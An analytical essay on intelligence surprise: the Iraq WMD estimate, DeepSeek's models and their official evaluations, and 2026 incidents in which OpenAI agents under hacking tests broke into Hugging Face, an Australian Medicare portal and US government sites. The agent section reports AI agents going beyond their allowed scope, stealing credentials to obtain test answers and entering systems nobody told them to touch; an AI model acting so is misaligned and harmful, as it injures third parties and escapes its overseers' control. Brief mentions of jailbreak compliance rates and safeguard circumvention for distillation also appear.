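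In 2004, after his capture, Saddam told the FBI agent George Piro that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react to his keeping inspectors out. As a prisoner, he had reasons to present his decisions as strategy, but other Iraqis told the ISG much the same. The bluff was unusual because his government kept insisting in public that it had no banned weapons. The uncertainty came from his obstruction of inspectors and from what he told his own side. In December 2002 he told his generals that Iraq had no such weapons, which surprised them. Some still expected him to produce something, because he had told them that they need only hold out for a week before he would "take over".

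Before the war, one source told American intelligence that Iraq would never admit it had no weapons of mass destruction, because doing so would amount to suicide in the Middle East. Several other sources said that Iraq had none. Intelligence officers tended to treat such reports as Iraqi disinformation.

### Whether better analysis would have reversed the judgment

The official inquiries agreed that the agencies had claimed more than their evidence supported. The Senate committee concluded in July 2004 that most of the key judgments were overstated or lacked support in the underlying reports. The Butler review found that British officials had relied on their intelligence more heavily than was justified. The WMD Commission called the American performance a "major intelligence failure", though it thought the suspicion that Iraq had kept some weapons was reasonable.

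Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied intelligence failures, argued that better analysis would have made the agencies less confident but would not have reversed their judgment. The commission took a similar view. Perhaps six or seven senior Iraqis knew that Saddam had halted the programs, and the agencies might not have believed even a spy among them. Saddam had used chemical weapons, lied about his programs and obstructed inspectors, so it was sensible to guess that he probably still had something.

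Jervis's argument is convincing for chemical and biological weapons. If analysts had discarded Curveball's reporting, they would probably have gone back to their late-1990s assessment that Iraq could have biological weapons. Even INR, the most skeptical agency on nuclear matters, did not dissent from the judgments that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

This argument is less convincing for the nuclear program, which many people would consider the most important of the three. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency said that without the tubes they would not have concluded that Iraq was reviving the program. The facts suggesting that the tubes were for rockets were available by August 2001, without a spy in Saddam's circle. If the two agencies had accepted those facts, only the Department of Energy would have had separate grounds for the majority view that Iraq was reviving the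 program, and those grounds were weak. The agencies would most likely have reached something close to INR's position, that Iraq wanted a bomb but there was no compelling evidence of a serious effort to build one.

Inspectors returned to Iraq in the autumn of 2002, and before the invasion the IAEA had concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. The agencies had better evidence in March 2003 than in October 2002, but they did not revise their main judgments. Between 1991 and 2003 they wrote no paper on whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons. The national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia told the WMD Commission that publishing the idea would have been very hard, even as an exercise in contrarian thinking.

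### Whether the estimate caused the war

Paul Pillar, who held that post before the invasion, later argued that the Bush administration had already decided on war and used intelligence to justify it. The order of events partly supports him. In May 2002 the White House wanted a public paper on Iraq's weapons but did not ask for a full estimate. Senators asked for one in September, when many analysts already thought war was inevitable. An estimate requested that late could help win votes in Congress, but it can hardly have given the administration the idea of going to war. But officials had been reading alarming daily reports about Iraq for years, so intelligence may have influenced them well before October 2002.

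Joshua Rovner, another political scientist, went further in *Fixing the Facts* (2011), arguing that once the administration had committed itself publicly, its pressure made the estimates themselves more certain. The WMD Commission found no evidence of this, and neither did an inquiry by the CIA's ombudsman. Every analyst the commission questioned denied having changed a judgment under political pressure.

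These denials are some evidence, but analysts may not notice that they are being influenced, or may not want to admit it. The commission also said it was "not authorized to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence assessments" (quoted in SourceWatch, *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*). For this reason the Carnegie Endowment (2005), a Washington think tank, said that nobody could tell from the report whether the White House had pushed the agencies too hard.

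The dates of the agencies' judgments are better evidence against Rovner than the denials are. The agencies raised their estimate of Iraq's biological weapons in 2000, before Bush took office, because of Curveball. The CIA adopted its view of the tubes in 2001. Foreign intelligence services also believed that Iraq had banned weapons, but this is weaker support than it looks because the services shared reports, often without naming the sources.

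Political pressure therefore probably did not create the belief that Iraq had these weapons, but it may well have made the belief harder to challenge. Some working-level analysts at the CIA's weapons center said that managers rewarded work that fitted the consensus and discouraged work that did not. This problem was not unique to Iraq. In an April 2004 survey, 17 percent of the center's analysts said that some managers with strong views made it hard to publish opposing ones, compared with 23 percent across the CIA's analytical branch.

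The war continued long after the invasion. Brown University's Costs of War project estimates that direct violence killed roughly 280,000 to 315,000 people in Iraq between March 2003 and March 2023, most of them civilians.

The NIE probably didn't make a good case for the war, even assuming its judgments were correct. It said that Saddam was for the time being avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States because he feared giving Washington a stronger reason to invade, but that he would probably attempt them if he believed his government's survival was at stake. If the NIE had been right about his weapons, an invasion would have been the most likely way to get him to use them.

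## DeepSeek, 2024–2026

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI developer based in Hangzhou and owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer. In January 2025 its models surprised American officials, who had not expected a Chinese company to come so close to the leading American companies. Many commentators then overestimated DeepSeek, assuming it had matched OpenAI for a few million dollars in total. Because its main models were open-weight, anyone could download and test them, so outsiders could check both judgments sooner than they could have checked claims about a secret program.

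### From the V3 paper to the market fall

DeepSeek released V3, a large language model, on 26 December 2024. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) claimed that V3 performed comparably to leading American models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and put the cost of training at $5.576 million. On 20 January 2025 the company released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI had released the first widely known reasoning model only a few months earlier. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the researchers started with thousands of worked examples and then relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to rewarded answers.

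On Monday 27 January 2025, American technology stocks fell sharply. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, lost about 17 percent of its value. Froman (2025) explained in *DeepSeek* that investors feared both Nvidia and the American AI industry were overvalued if a newcomer could compete using less advanced chips. The $5.6 million figure that alarmed them had already been public for a month. Prices partly recovered later in the week.

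Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations, and many American developers, said they were surprised by DeepSeek. Katrina Mulligan, who handles OpenAI's relations with military and intelligence officials, gave one reason at a conference, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, it told officials, including some on the National Security Council, that it thought it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek appeared about five months later. OpenAI's estimate was therefore about right, but Mulligan said the company had not expected the first laboratory to catch up to be Chinese.

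### What was public beforehand

There had been signs for more than a year. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article, lists some of them, and DeepSeek's own publications supply others:

- Chinese media had profiled the company since 2023, describing its pursuit of AGI and its "massive" office of 1,950 square meters.
- SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, had published several pieces on DeepSeek's capabilities.
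- DeepSeek had already described two of V3's main cost-saving methods in its 2024 paper on V2, the previous model.
- On 20 November 2024, according to the release list kept by DeepSeek (2025), it launched R1-Lite, a forerunner of R1.
- A week later the newsletter ChinaTalk published an interview with the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and called DeepSeek "the quiet giant" leading China's AI race.

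Some of these signs were much more informative than others. Plenty of Chinese start-ups had large offices and flattering press, and the Cipher Brief article concedes that the right one might have been very hard to pick out in 2023. There was much less excuse for missing DeepSeek by late November 2024, because R1-Lite had shown that it was working on reasoning models soon after OpenAI, and the V2 paper had explained how it might train them cheaply.

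It isn't clear how much American intelligence agencies knew. Some Pentagon employees reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as the autumn of 2024, but that doesn't show that anyone had assessed its significance. The Cipher Brief infers from the officials' surprise that the agencies had not warned them. That is plausible, but officials might not have read a classified warning, or might have ignored one and then said they were surprised.

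### What the $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek calculated V3's training cost by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Pre-training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text, took 2.664 million of those hours. Training it to handle longer documents took another 119,000, and the later training that makes a model useful as an assistant took 5,000. DeepSeek said in its paper that this cost excluded earlier research and experiments.

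The $5.6 million figure also excluded substantial costs that the paper did not list. DeepSeek used its own cluster of 2,048 chips, which would have taken about 57 days to run the reported hours. The calculation includes neither the full purchase price of those chips nor salaries. V3 was also trained on outputs from a model in the R1 series, whose development was presumably a separate expense. So $5.6 million was roughly the cost of running the final training once, after DeepSeek had worked out how to do it.

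As a count of chip time, the claim is believable. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only some of its parts. It has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) but uses 37 billion of them at a time. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter in use and each token, or fragment of text. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total is about

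6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Spread over 2.788 million chip-hours, the training computation comes to about 330 trillion operations per second for each chip, well within what the chip can do. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) made a similar check with slightly different assumptions and predicted about 2.5 million hours. Both calculations rely on DeepSeek's figure for the amount of text, so neither is fully independent, but the company would not have needed a secret cluster to train V3 as it described.

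DeepSeek's saving was also real. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta that did no better on tests. Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours to train its model, about 11 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3, and its chips were better.

In September 2025 DeepSeek first disclosed R1's training cost, in a paper in *Nature*. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the training cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the underlying model. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* reports that DeepSeek trained R1 for 80 hours on 512 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost only about $82,000. The $294,000 must therefore include other work, probably the training of R1-Zero, an earlier experimental model. Headlines that gave R1's price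 as $294,000 left out about 95 percent of even the narrow cost that DeepSeek had reported for R1 and its underlying model.

### Estimates of its chips and the charge of copying

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) said that DeepSeek reportedly used "tens of thousands" of Nvidia chips restricted from export to China. This is consistent with the V3 paper, because a company may train its best model on 2,048 chips and use others for experiments or running its chatbot. But if the report is right, DeepSeek is a much larger operation than the $5.6 million figure suggests. At a hypothetical $20,000 each, 20,000 chips would cost $400 million.

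The committee's wording also leaves open whether DeepSeek broke any rules. The committee referred to chips "currently restricted", some of which may have been legal to sell when DeepSeek bought them. Nvidia had designed the H800, the chip used for V3 and R1, for the restricted Chinese market. In 2025 DeepSeek acknowledged for the first time that it also owned A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and said it had used them for early experiments with smaller models.

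A second dispute concerns distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. The committee thought it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had done this unlawfully with American models. Its report cited testimony from OpenAI, which, according to Gizmodo, told the panel that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract reasoning outputs and had used its models to grade answers and filter training data. OpenAI is well placed to know because it can see how people use its service, but it was also accusing a competitor. DeepSeek's researchers said that R1's success did not hinge on training on rivals' outputs. That denial is narrow, and both sides could be right if DeepSeek used some American outputs but did not depend on them.

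Estimates of what DeepSeek might do next depend partly on whether it learned mainly from its rivals' models or worked out the methods for itself. A company that relies on its rivals' models can follow them cheaply but may struggle to overtake them, while one that has worked out its own methods could go further. DeepSeek had published enough of its methods to show real engineering skill, so copying can't be the whole explanation for its progress.

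### Two readings of the same release

American presidents had restricted exports of advanced chips to China to slow its AI development. Rush Doshi, one of the experts whose views Froman collected, described two schools of thought about whether DeepSeek had shown the policy to be a mistake. "Downplayers" suspected that the company had a hidden supply of advanced chips, and argued that the controls worked and would matter more as AI needed more computing. "Hypers" argued that the controls were failing because DeepSeek had got around them, either by obtaining chips anyway or by learning to manage with fewer. Doshi thought it was too early to say.

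Liang's own remarks fit neither school neatly. In the ChinaTalk interview, he said DeepSeek's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. If so, the controls were hurting the company but did not stop it from building V3. They may even have led to some of its efficiency, because its engineers had to program their chips at a low level to get around limits on how fast data could move.

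A third reading was that anyone following costs should have expected a model roughly like V3. Fist (2025), in *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, told a House subcommittee that developing a model of given ability gets about four times cheaper every year. He compared V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which performed about as well and had reportedly finished training eight months earlier. By his estimate, Claude would have needed 20,000 of DeepSeek's chips for three months, and V3 needed about 2,000. Fist concluded that V3 "wasn't too far off" the trend.

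His numbers do not quite fit this claim. If costs fall fourfold in a year, they fall by a factor of 4^(8/12), or about 2.5, in eight months. V3 was about ten times cheaper, so it beat the trend by a factor of four, which is about a year's progress. Part of that gap may be error, since the figure for Claude is an outside estimate and the two models were not identical in ability. But even if DeepSeek was a full year ahead on cost, it had reached a level that American companies had already passed. It had not shown that advanced AI no longer needed large amounts of compute.

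Fist rejected the popular label "Sputnik moment" for DeepSeek. He said that Sputnik was a leap in capability, whereas DeepSeek's best work was about eight months behind the American state of the art.

### The response in Washington

Fist's main complaint was that the government lacked its own expertise. DeepSeek's research was public and officials knew that it relied on American chips, but its impact still surprised Washington. He recalled a similar surprise in 2023, when the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with a more advanced Chinese-made chip than Americans had expected. In his account, the government's first reaction to DeepSeek relied entirely on the company's own analysis of what its models could do, because no American agency had an independent one ready. He wanted a technical team that could assess foreign models before they made headlines.

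Companies were already doing some of this work. Anthropic had tested DeepSeek's R1 and testified that the model would answer questions about biological weapons. In written answers to Congress, Anthropic (2025) urged lawmakers to permanently authorize the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models.

The House Select Committee published its findings on 16 April 2025, eight days after Fist testified. Besides the claims about chips and distillation, the committee said that DeepSeek's app sent Americans' data to China through a company linked to the Chinese military, and that the model covertly shaped its answers to suit the Chinese government. It recommended stronger export controls and preparation for "strategic surprise" in AI. By then the Trump administration had also restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed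 to comply with the earlier rules. Claims Journal (2025) reported that Nvidia expected write-downs of up to $5.5 billion as a result.

Congress had no agreed figure for how far ahead American companies were. Fist had just put the lead at eight months, but the committee opened its report by citing an unnamed American AI executive who put it at about three months and dismissed claims of 18 months.

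### Official tests of DeepSeek's models

On 30 September 2025, eight months after R1's release, CAISI published an evaluation comparing R1, an updated R1 and a newer model, V3.1, with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model did better than the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them, and solved over 20 percent more of the software and cybersecurity tasks. DeepSeek's models were also easier to misuse. When evaluators used a common technique for getting around safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

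The evaluation also found that an American model of similar ability cost 35 percent less to use, on average, despite DeepSeek's reputation for cheapness. That figure does not measure the cost of training, which was the subject of the argument in January. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that American AI "dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", a stronger claim than test scores alone can support.

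DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company said that its top version was slightly behind the best American models on reasoning, which suggested a lag of about three to six months. CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, and put the lag at about eight months. The scores below are the percentages of tasks each model solved.

| Test | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
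|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71 | 46 | 32 (estimated from a sample) |
| Translating programs between languages (PortBench, not public) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set) | 79 | 63 | 46 |

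DeepSeek V4 nearly matched the other models in mathematics and science but fell well behind on hacking and on the two tests whose questions were not public. A developer can tune a model to well-known tests, deliberately or not, and some public questions may end up in the training data. Part of the pattern could also arise without either, because a test cannot show much difference between models that all score above 90 percent.

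CAISI combined the results using a method from school examinations that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. Each additional 200 points on the resulting scale triples the odds that a model solves a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times those of V4 Pro. On a task where V4 Pro had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

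CAISI is part of a government that wants American companies to lead, so its findings call for some caution. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported, in DeepSeek's favor, that V4 Pro was cheaper to use on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in price and ability.

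### DeepSeek's later releases in 2026

By the summer of 2026, DeepSeek was no longer an exception. Business Standard's *China's AI advance creates 'death zone' for rival US model makers* counted five notable Chinese releases in eight weeks, including models from Alibaba and Moonshot AI. The analyst Poe Zhao told the newspaper that China now seemed to have "a repeatable system" for producing models close to the frontier. These releases are evidence that R1 was not a fluke, but they do not show how much the Chinese companies relied on the outputs of American models, and accusations of distillation continued.

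DeepSeek followed V4 with V4.1 Flash in September and an update on 17 October. The company said the update beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on a software test, by 77 to 74. Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance* lists the update's price as $0.59 to $1.19 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Opus 5. The prices are easy to verify, but the scores deserve some skepticism because V4 had looked better on DeepSeek's chosen tests than on CAISI's.

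These releases mostly support the view that DeepSeek was an efficient follower on a steep but familiar cost trend. Fist's estimate for V3 and CAISI's for V4 used different methods, but both put it about eight months behind. In testimony to Congress, Mahmood (2026) cited an average lag of seven months for Chinese models since 2023. Access to chips also still seemed to limit the company. By the same rule of thumb as before, V4 Pro took only about three times as much computing to pre-train as V3 had 16 months earlier. In October 2026 DeepSeek's service failed for about five hours, and The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model* reports that some experts blamed a shortage of computing power.

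The case that export controls were failing gained some support that autumn. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were only 3 percent behind on one benchmark, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that DeepSeek had also begun working with Huawei on software for Chinese-made AI chips. If those chips become good enough, American export controls will have less effect on what DeepSeek can build.

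## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

In the summer of 2026, several organizations had to find out who had broken into their computers. The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing. An AI agent is a program in which a language model runs code, browses the web and takes other actions to complete a task. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to enter these particular systems.

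An intrusion like this could cause an unusual kind of false alarm, in which the victim correctly detects a break-in but wrongly concludes that a foreign government ordered it. As far as published accounts show, no company or official blamed a foreign state for any of the 2026 incidents below, but the victims often waited a long time for the true explanation.

| Target | Agents active | OpenAI aware | Victim told | Time without the true explanation |
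|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 7 to 9 days |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | 11 August | 10 September | About 83 days |
| US government sites | Summer | Date not published | In the weeks before 25 September | Unknown |

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On 16 July, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an "autonomous AI agent system" had broken into part of its infrastructure over a weekend and taken several credentials. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It did not know which model had powered the agents and named no suspect.

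NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports that the company first thought an AI agent had acted on its own. The disclosure is more ambiguous. It refers to an "attacker" who might have used either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an unrestricted open-weight one, which sounds more like a person using agents on purpose. "Autonomous" may have meant only that no human directed each step.

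OpenAI apparently did not know that its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face went public (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI says in its technical report that it detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials its investigators had found. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already revoked them, and that OpenAI learned from this that it was responsible. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

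Hugging Face therefore did not learn the true explanation until nine days after the attack began and seven days after it ended. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the public learned it five days after the first disclosure. It also quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

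In its public statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) explained that the models were taking a test of hacking ability and had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers. That motive would have been hard to guess, because an investigator who found stolen credentials and copied code would more naturally suspect espionage.

It is also debatable how far this was an accident. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told NPR that people had chosen to switch off the safeguards and that the system had followed its instructions. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, stressed that the agent had picked its target with almost no direction. Both can be right, because OpenAI had told the agent to hack but not to hack Hugging Face. That distinction might not reassure a foreign government if one of its companies had been the victim.

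### The Australian Medicare portal

The Australian case took much longer to come to light. Before dawn on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for an internal test. It got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved some non-public files. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

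TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach happened. The gap is 83 days by either country's calendar, because the 84-day count uses the American date for the breach and the Australian date for the notice. OpenAI knew about the breach for about the last 29 days before it notified the government. The company attributed this part of the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

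The notice was an email to a mailbox for tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the response through almost 100 pages of messages the government released in November. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not notice the email until the following afternoon, nearly 36 hours after it arrived. Its staff handled it as a routine report of a security flaw. The agency's security chief told colleagues about "a potential vulnerability", and his team did not confirm the flaw until 15 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived and three months after the breach.

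The officials did not form a false explanation of the breach during those three months because they had not noticed it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it. This failure may have been lucky in one respect. The agent had created a small test file on the server. If Australian analysts had found traces of it in July, they would have known that someone had entered a government health system, but nobody could have told them who, since OpenAI did not yet know either.

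The government set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime. By December the affair had strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law, which it hopes to introduce in 2027.

### US government websites

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used American government sites in unexpected ways. Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026) describes three cases:

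- Agents accessed public information on two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets.
- An agent accessed public data from the Census Bureau. It did so with login details it had found online, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*.
- An agent that appeared to be OpenAI's tried a rudimentary hack on the website of the Education Department's civil rights office and failed. The research group Transluce reported this one, and OpenAI was still investigating it.

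The Hindustan Times says that the activity took place "this summer" and that OpenAI notified the agencies "in recent weeks", so the delay could be anything from a few days to about three months. Nothing in the agencies' replies suggests that they had noticed the activity or suspected an attack. The SEC said it was not aware of any unauthorized access to nonpublic information, and the Education Department said it had found no effect on its website or databases.

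Transluce also found suspicious activity on sites belonging to the Justice Department and several states, and said some of it was "not clearly attributable to OpenAI". That part was still unexplained when the explanations for the other incidents became public.

### Why an unordered intrusion could pass for a state's attack

States were already using AI to break into computers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a Chinese espionage campaign in which its model Claude had automated 80 to 90 percent of the work, according to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025). A Center for AI Safety newsletter cites an August 2026 Bloomberg report that Chinese state-sponsored hackers using AI had more than doubled their volume of attacks. An investigator who finds that AI agents ran an intrusion can therefore infer little about whether a government was behind it. Identifying the model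 would not answer that question either, since the Chinese campaign that Anthropic reported used an American model.

The agents' methods are not distinctive either. In Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026), Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress says that an intrusion by an AI agent would not play out "all that differently" from one run by a human. The main differences are speed and scale, and a well-equipped state could match an agent on both.

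In these circumstances it is sensible to suspect a deliberate attack first. Suppose that 95 of every 100 AI-driven intrusions into government networks are deliberate and five are accidents (the numbers are invented). An investigator who always assumes an attack will be right 95 times. But any of the other five could do a lot of damage if it happened during a crisis and the government acted before the agents' owner came forward.

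Asking the suspected country whether it was responsible might not help, because it may not know. If Hugging Face had asked OpenAI on 16 July, OpenAI would probably have said no in good faith. The Standard's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report from September, gives two more examples of how little the company knew. OpenAI's agents had begun probing Hugging Face by 13 May. OpenAI disclosed part of this in August, but an independent researcher in Germany found the rest only in September, four months after the probing began. OpenAI employees also realized that their AI was responsible for activity on RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after an outside group, the Nightingale Collective, had discovered it.

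A government in the same position would sincerely but wrongly deny involvement. After tracing the agents to an American or Chinese company, its rival would assume the denial was a lie. The AI-incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 would have the same weakness, because each government can share only what it knows.

The Hugging Face case was easier to resolve because both companies were based in the United States, on good terms and willing to compare evidence. It would have been much harder if the test answers had been on a Chinese AI developer's servers. Chinese investigators would have found that American AI agents had entered a rival company's production systems and copied private code. They would expect traces like these from the early, covert stages of sabotage under MAIM.

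Governments may also lose control of their own agents. An article in Just Security warns that this could be far more dangerous than the incidents of 2026 if the agents' task was to attack real targets, because it could lead to escalation. If a state sent an agent to spy on one network and it damaged another, the state could hardly explain that it had ordered a different attack without admitting to the espionage.

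### Accidents that look like sabotage, and sabotage that looks like an accident

People can also misjudge who caused damage to an AI project. A small example occurred at OpenAI a week before the Hugging Face intrusion. Late on 4 July, a service that supplied software to the company's research systems stopped working. The next day, staff investigating the outage found signs that someone had gained administrator-level control of the service, including an unauthorized user account. The company's own agents were responsible. The staff had a useful clue, because they had traced an alert on 27 June to a hacking test. Without that clue, the outage might easily have looked like foreign sabotage, since it hit a leading American AI company on Independence Day and there was evidence of an intruder.

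Most failures at a data center have ordinary causes, such as broken chips, software bugs, and faults in power or cooling systems. A training run can also go wrong because of bad data or an engineer's mistake. A saboteur who wanted to escape retaliation would try to imitate such failures. The milder attacks that Delaney lists, such as hacking a training run or damaging a cable, are well suited to this.

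If the victim mistakes sabotage for an accident, it will repair the damage and carry on. The saboteur gains some time but deters no one, because the victim does not know it was warned. The saboteur could prevent this mistake by claiming responsibility, but that would invite retaliation. If the victim mistakes an accident for sabotage, it may retaliate against a state that did nothing.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that a state could misread an act of sabotage, such as a cyberattack, and escalate needlessly. They want it to be common knowledge that each side is ready to sabotage the other's AI projects, so that the victim of a limited attack can recognize that it is limited.

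This would probably help when an attack has really taken place, but it could make accidents harder to recognize. Suppose that a large data center has 20 serious failures a year from ordinary causes. If its operators expect one act of sabotage in ten years, the chance that any given failure is sabotage is 0.1 in 20.1, or about 0.5 percent. If a rival's threats lead them to expect five acts a year, the chance rises to 5 in 25, or 20 percent, even if the rival has not yet done anything. (These figures are again invented, and good forensic evidence would often settle the question.)

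The incidents of 2026 have also made it easier to disguise an attack as an accident. A state caught hacking into a rival's data center can now claim that an agent escaped from a test. Because this has happened to OpenAI, the rival could not dismiss the claim as absurd, and it might be unable to check the claim unless the accused state handed over its records.

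## Why outsiders cannot easily tell how close a rival is to a capability jump

A government that suspects sabotage can examine its own computers, but the computers it would need to examine to learn how close a rival is to a capability jump are in another country. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that assessments of what it can do are often wrong.

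How close a developer is to a capability jump depends mostly on how good its algorithms are, what unreleased models it has, and how much of its research AI systems already do. Outsiders can seldom observe any of these, so they have to infer them from chip purchases, data centers, power use, hiring and released models.

### What outsiders can see

Large data centers are fairly easy to measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, uses the chillers and cooling towers visible in satellite and aerial images to estimate how much power a site can use, then checks the estimate against permits and company statements. TechSpot reports that these estimates can be off by a factor of two, depending on how fast the cooling fans turn. Coverage is also uneven. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which charts Epoch's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites are in China, because the data is limited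 to what researchers can verify from open sources. An intelligence agency would presumably find more.

But even an exact count of a rival's chips would be a poor guide to its progress. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and also estimates how much computation went into training some of the models:

| Model | Developer | Training computation (operations) | Index score |
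|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI (China) | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

Grok 4 took more than seven times as much computation as GPT-5 and scored lower. Kimi K2 Thinking, released four months after Grok 4, came within three points of it with less than one percent of the computation. Epoch calls the computation figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but they would have to be badly wrong for computation to predict the scores.

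The same problem arises with whole countries. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, yet the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. At that pace, a 16-fold difference is about 21 months of growth, so an analyst who judged by compute alone would overestimate China's lag by a factor of about three. The actual lag is shorter partly because Chinese developers can learn from American models, and partly because no country puts all its chips into one model.

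Other indicators make China look closer than it is. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* explains why several of them are misleading. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and spare power is little use for AI without advanced chips. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, although the return of a few prominent researchers to China can look like a brain drain.

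Released models are better evidence, though DeepSeek's V4 did worse relative to its rivals on tests whose questions were not public. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that many AI companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they trail, although it describes the resulting scores as genuine. A model may therefore improve on those benchmarks without getting much better at AI research.

### Arnold's four problems

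In AI Frontiers, Arnold identifies four obstacles to the mutual observation that MAIM needs:

- States watch the wrong things. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang stress compute, chips and data centers, but an advance could come from a new algorithm, a new architecture or a way of learning from less data. Arnold's example is DeepSeek's R1.
- Progress may be too fast. A laboratory might make a breakthrough and put it to use before its rivals had a clear picture of what had happened.
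- There are too many places to watch. Besides the many American and Chinese laboratories, allied countries have developers too, such as Mistral in France.
- Spying can itself provoke a rival. A state that steals files to find out how far a project has come could also use them to get there first.

The spying Arnold proposes may make a rival's progress harder to estimate. Satellites can photograph a data center, but algorithms are inside companies, so a state that wants to track them has to recruit employees or break into networks. The targeted company can't tell whether the state wants to monitor its work or copy it, and will probably tighten security either way. During the Cold War the superpowers tacitly gave each other some leeway to spy, but Arnold considers it an open question whether the United States and China would do the same.

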